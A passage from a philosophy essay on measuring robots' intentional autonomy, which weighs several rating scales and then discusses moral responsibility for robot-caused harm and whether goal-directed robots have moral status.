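| Resistance to disturbance | 9 | 6 |
| Length of pursuit | 9 | 2 |
| Range of means | 2 | 8 |
| Level at which it sets goals | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 21 | 23 |

The tidying robot scores higher if all four scales count equally, but the inspector leads 30 to 29 if resistance to disturbance counts double. The definition doesn't specify which weighting is right.

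Each scale also has its own faults. A heavy robot may resist a shove because of its weight, so only corrections that use the goal representation should count. Long pursuit can be a defect, as when a robot spends a week driving towards a charger it has reason to think is gone. A robot may have a wide range of means because it has better arms, which would give it more physical autonomy without making it more goal-oriented. The level at which a robot sets goals overlaps with cognitive autonomy.

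Kim and colleagues' examples suggest more than one scale for autonomy. Their fully specified robot keeps going to a set location despite alternative rewards, which suggests that autonomy depends on how well a robot resists distraction or how long it pursues a goal. Since people fixed this robot's behaviour in advance, a high rating can't depend on the robot setting its own goals. Their game-playing robot picks whichever move gives it the best chance of winning, which suggests that the range of means a robot can use matters. They also mention a robot that decides for itself which level of autonomy to use, which suggests that the level at which a robot makes decisions matters.

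Shared autonomy makes the problem harder because, if it is highest when human and robot are about equally involved, we need a way to compare their involvement. A robot's recovery from 19 disturbances out of 20 can't be compared with anything the operator does. A better measure might be the share of the behaviour that each party's goal controls. If a person steers an arm towards a shelf for 6 seconds and the arm then uses its own stored target to grasp a box for 4 seconds, the robot's share is 40%. But this measure wouldn't distinguish the pipe inspector from the tidying robot when they work alone, because both would score 100%.

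It may be better to give up a single scale and compare robots only where the comparison is clear. One robot would have more intentional autonomy than another if it scored at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. An inspector that recovered from 19 disturbances would then rank above an otherwise identical one that recovered from 10, but neither the inspector nor the tidying robot would rank above the other. López-Díaz and Gershenson use this kind of ordering, called a partial order, for their own conditions, and regard the pairs it leaves unranked as a finding rather than a defect. Kim and colleagues could do the same, though they would have to replace their vertical axis with something more complicated.

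### Responsibility

If the planner runs over someone's foot on its way to the charger, its goal helps explain what happened, but blaming the robot would require much more. On most views, a responsible agent must be able to understand that hurting people is wrong and act on that understanding. Kim and colleagues treat moral reasoning as part of cognitive autonomy, so a robot could have a great deal of intentional autonomy without any capacity for moral reasoning.

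In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict or control everything the machines learn to do. Popa replies that the gap appears only when people ignore human goals. In Matthias's example, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Popa argues that the robot was entertaining the child, as its designers wanted, but broke a safety norm that they should have built in. She therefore traces responsibility back to the designers, and perhaps to the institutions that approved the toy.

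This explains who should fix the toy better than it explains who deserves blame for the first injury. Popa agrees that people should not be blamed for things they didn't fully control, and suggests that responsibility may be collective. Köhler points out that people use such systems as instruments, which could make the user responsible as well as the designer. In the case of the foot, the user might be whoever sent the planner down a crowded corridor.

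*How to Count AIs* argues that good governance can't rely only on holding people accountable for their AI agents, because the agents pursue goals through decisions that people don't fully control. This is a claim about which legal arrangements would work best. A legislature could make a robot's insurance fund pay for the injured foot without deciding that the robot was to blame.

### Moral status

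Whether a robot can be responsible is a different question from whether people owe it anything. A newborn baby is responsible for nothing, but adults have duties towards it. Philosophers say that a being has moral status if what happens to it matters morally for its own sake.

On some views, having desires or goals is enough to have interests, because a being is better off when it gets what it wants. If any represented goal counted as a desire, changing the planner's destination from "charger" to "door" would frustrate one of its interests, which hardly anyone would accept. Defenders of these views usually require more, such as a desire that fits into a wider set of beliefs and plans, or one that the being would endorse if it thought about it. The planner has no such desires, but a robot that could compare and revise its goals would come closer. The self-maintenance accounts suggest another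 way to narrow the view, by counting only goals whose failure threatens the system itself.

On other views, only conscious beings have moral status. Peter Singer, for example, holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Kim and colleagues' two conditions don't imply that the robot feels anything, so on these views even very high intentional autonomy would not be enough to give a robot moral status. Intentional autonomy wouldn't be necessary either. If the wanderer felt pain whenever it hit a wall, people would have a reason to pad the walls, even though it was never trying to go anywhere.
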